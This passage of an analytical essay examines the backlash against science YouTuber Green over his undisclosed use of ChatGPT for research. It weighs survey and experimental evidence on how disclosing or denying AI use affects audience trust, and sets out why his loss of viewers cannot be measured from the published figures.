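But people can use chatbots without approving of them. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from the same Pew survey of 5,119 adults that 49% use chatbots, 40% expect AI to make society worse, and 59% don't trust companies to manage it responsibly. Viewers who ask ChatGPT about stars may also expect better from a person whose job is to explain stars.

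### Strangers and long-time fans

Most of these experiments measured how people reacted to a stranger or an invented news outlet after reading one or a few texts. Licenji and Hoxha list reliance on single articles and online panels as a weakness of the research they reviewed. Green's viewers can judge him by years of videos, and some have watched him since they were children.

That history could help him or hurt him. Two of Prajod and colleagues' participants said that they care more about who discloses AI use than about what is disclosed, and that they would trust certain journalists to use AI responsibly. Fans who know Green's work might give him the same benefit of the doubt. But they might also feel let down in a way that experiments with strangers and fictional news outlets don't capture, because participants have no earlier promises from those sources and didn't grow up feeling close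 to them. The CDC was a real and familiar source, and its reputation did not fully protect it from a penalty.

The experiments also ended soon after the disclosure, usually within an hour, so they can't show whether trust recovers over the next fifty videos. That matters more to Green than the reaction on the first day.

### How many viewers Green lost

Nobody seems to have published figures showing how many subscribers left. On 5 August Cobb put hankschannel at 3.2 million subscribers, and on 27 August the University of Technology Sydney commentary put it at more than 3 million, but neither gave a count from before the controversy. A figure rounded to 3.2 million could also stay the same while tens of thousands of people left. Cobb's later article calls the backlash "swift and strong", but that describes what people said online. The coverage doesn't compare Green's video views, donations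 or sponsorships before and after, so the size of the backlash is unknown.

Even a clear drop in views would be hard to interpret. Green had announced that he would make fewer videos, which lowers a channel's total views whether or not anyone is angry. *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026) reported that YouTube also announced in August that it would change how it counts views. Subscriber counts are hard to interpret too, because people who lose interest in a channel often don't unsubscribe, and the publicity may have brought in new viewers. A fairer test would compare Green's views per video with those of similar science channels over the same months, since a change in counting should affect them all.

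### Can disclosure and denial both fail?

Axios argued that neither disclosure nor denial is sure to protect someone suspected of using AI. Its two main examples, Green and the novelist Jerry Falade, support only part of that claim. Both men denied that AI had written their words, and Green admitted to using it for research only after viewers became suspicious. The denials and Green's late admission didn't protect them, but neither case shows whether early disclosure would have.

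Green's one early disclosure of AI use, a video about building the Artemis app with Claude, apparently drew little backlash. This suggests that admitting AI use doesn't always destroy viewers' trust. They might still have objected to ChatGPT in his videos, though, because research is closer to his usual work than coding is.

The experiments support Axios to the extent that early disclosure usually reduces trust in the person who discloses. But losing a fifth of someone's trust is much less serious than losing a career, and being exposed reduces trust more, so early disclosure is less risky even though both choices can fail.

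Axios's claim about denial has stronger support. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to rate summaries of research papers. The raters couldn't reliably tell which summaries an LLM had written or edited, but their guesses affected how clear and credible they found the text. A writer who has never used a chatbot can therefore lose credibility when readers wrongly guess that an LLM was involved. Yet the same raters gave their best ratings to summaries that a human had written and an LLM had revised.

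Denying AI use can also fail because people disagree about what counts as AI. Axios describes a Deadline headline that implied the director Gregg Araki had used generative AI in a film, when the tool was a kind of audio processing much older than LLMs. But readers criticised Deadline for the headline, which suggests they are more open to nuance than Axios acknowledges.

None of these experiments tested a denial made after a public accusation. The denial attributed to the CDC came before anyone had raised the subject, and participants who saw it learned more than those told at the start that AI had made the posts. Someone who says "no AI" to an unsuspicious audience is in a much easier position than Green was after the clip went viral.

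Green would probably have done better to publish a notice early, but only if it was complete. If he had told viewers in July that ChatGPT helped him find papers, and they had then learned that he was also speaking from its notes, the notice would have looked like a cover-up. By his own account, he had lost track of his process, so he may not have been able to write an accurate notice.
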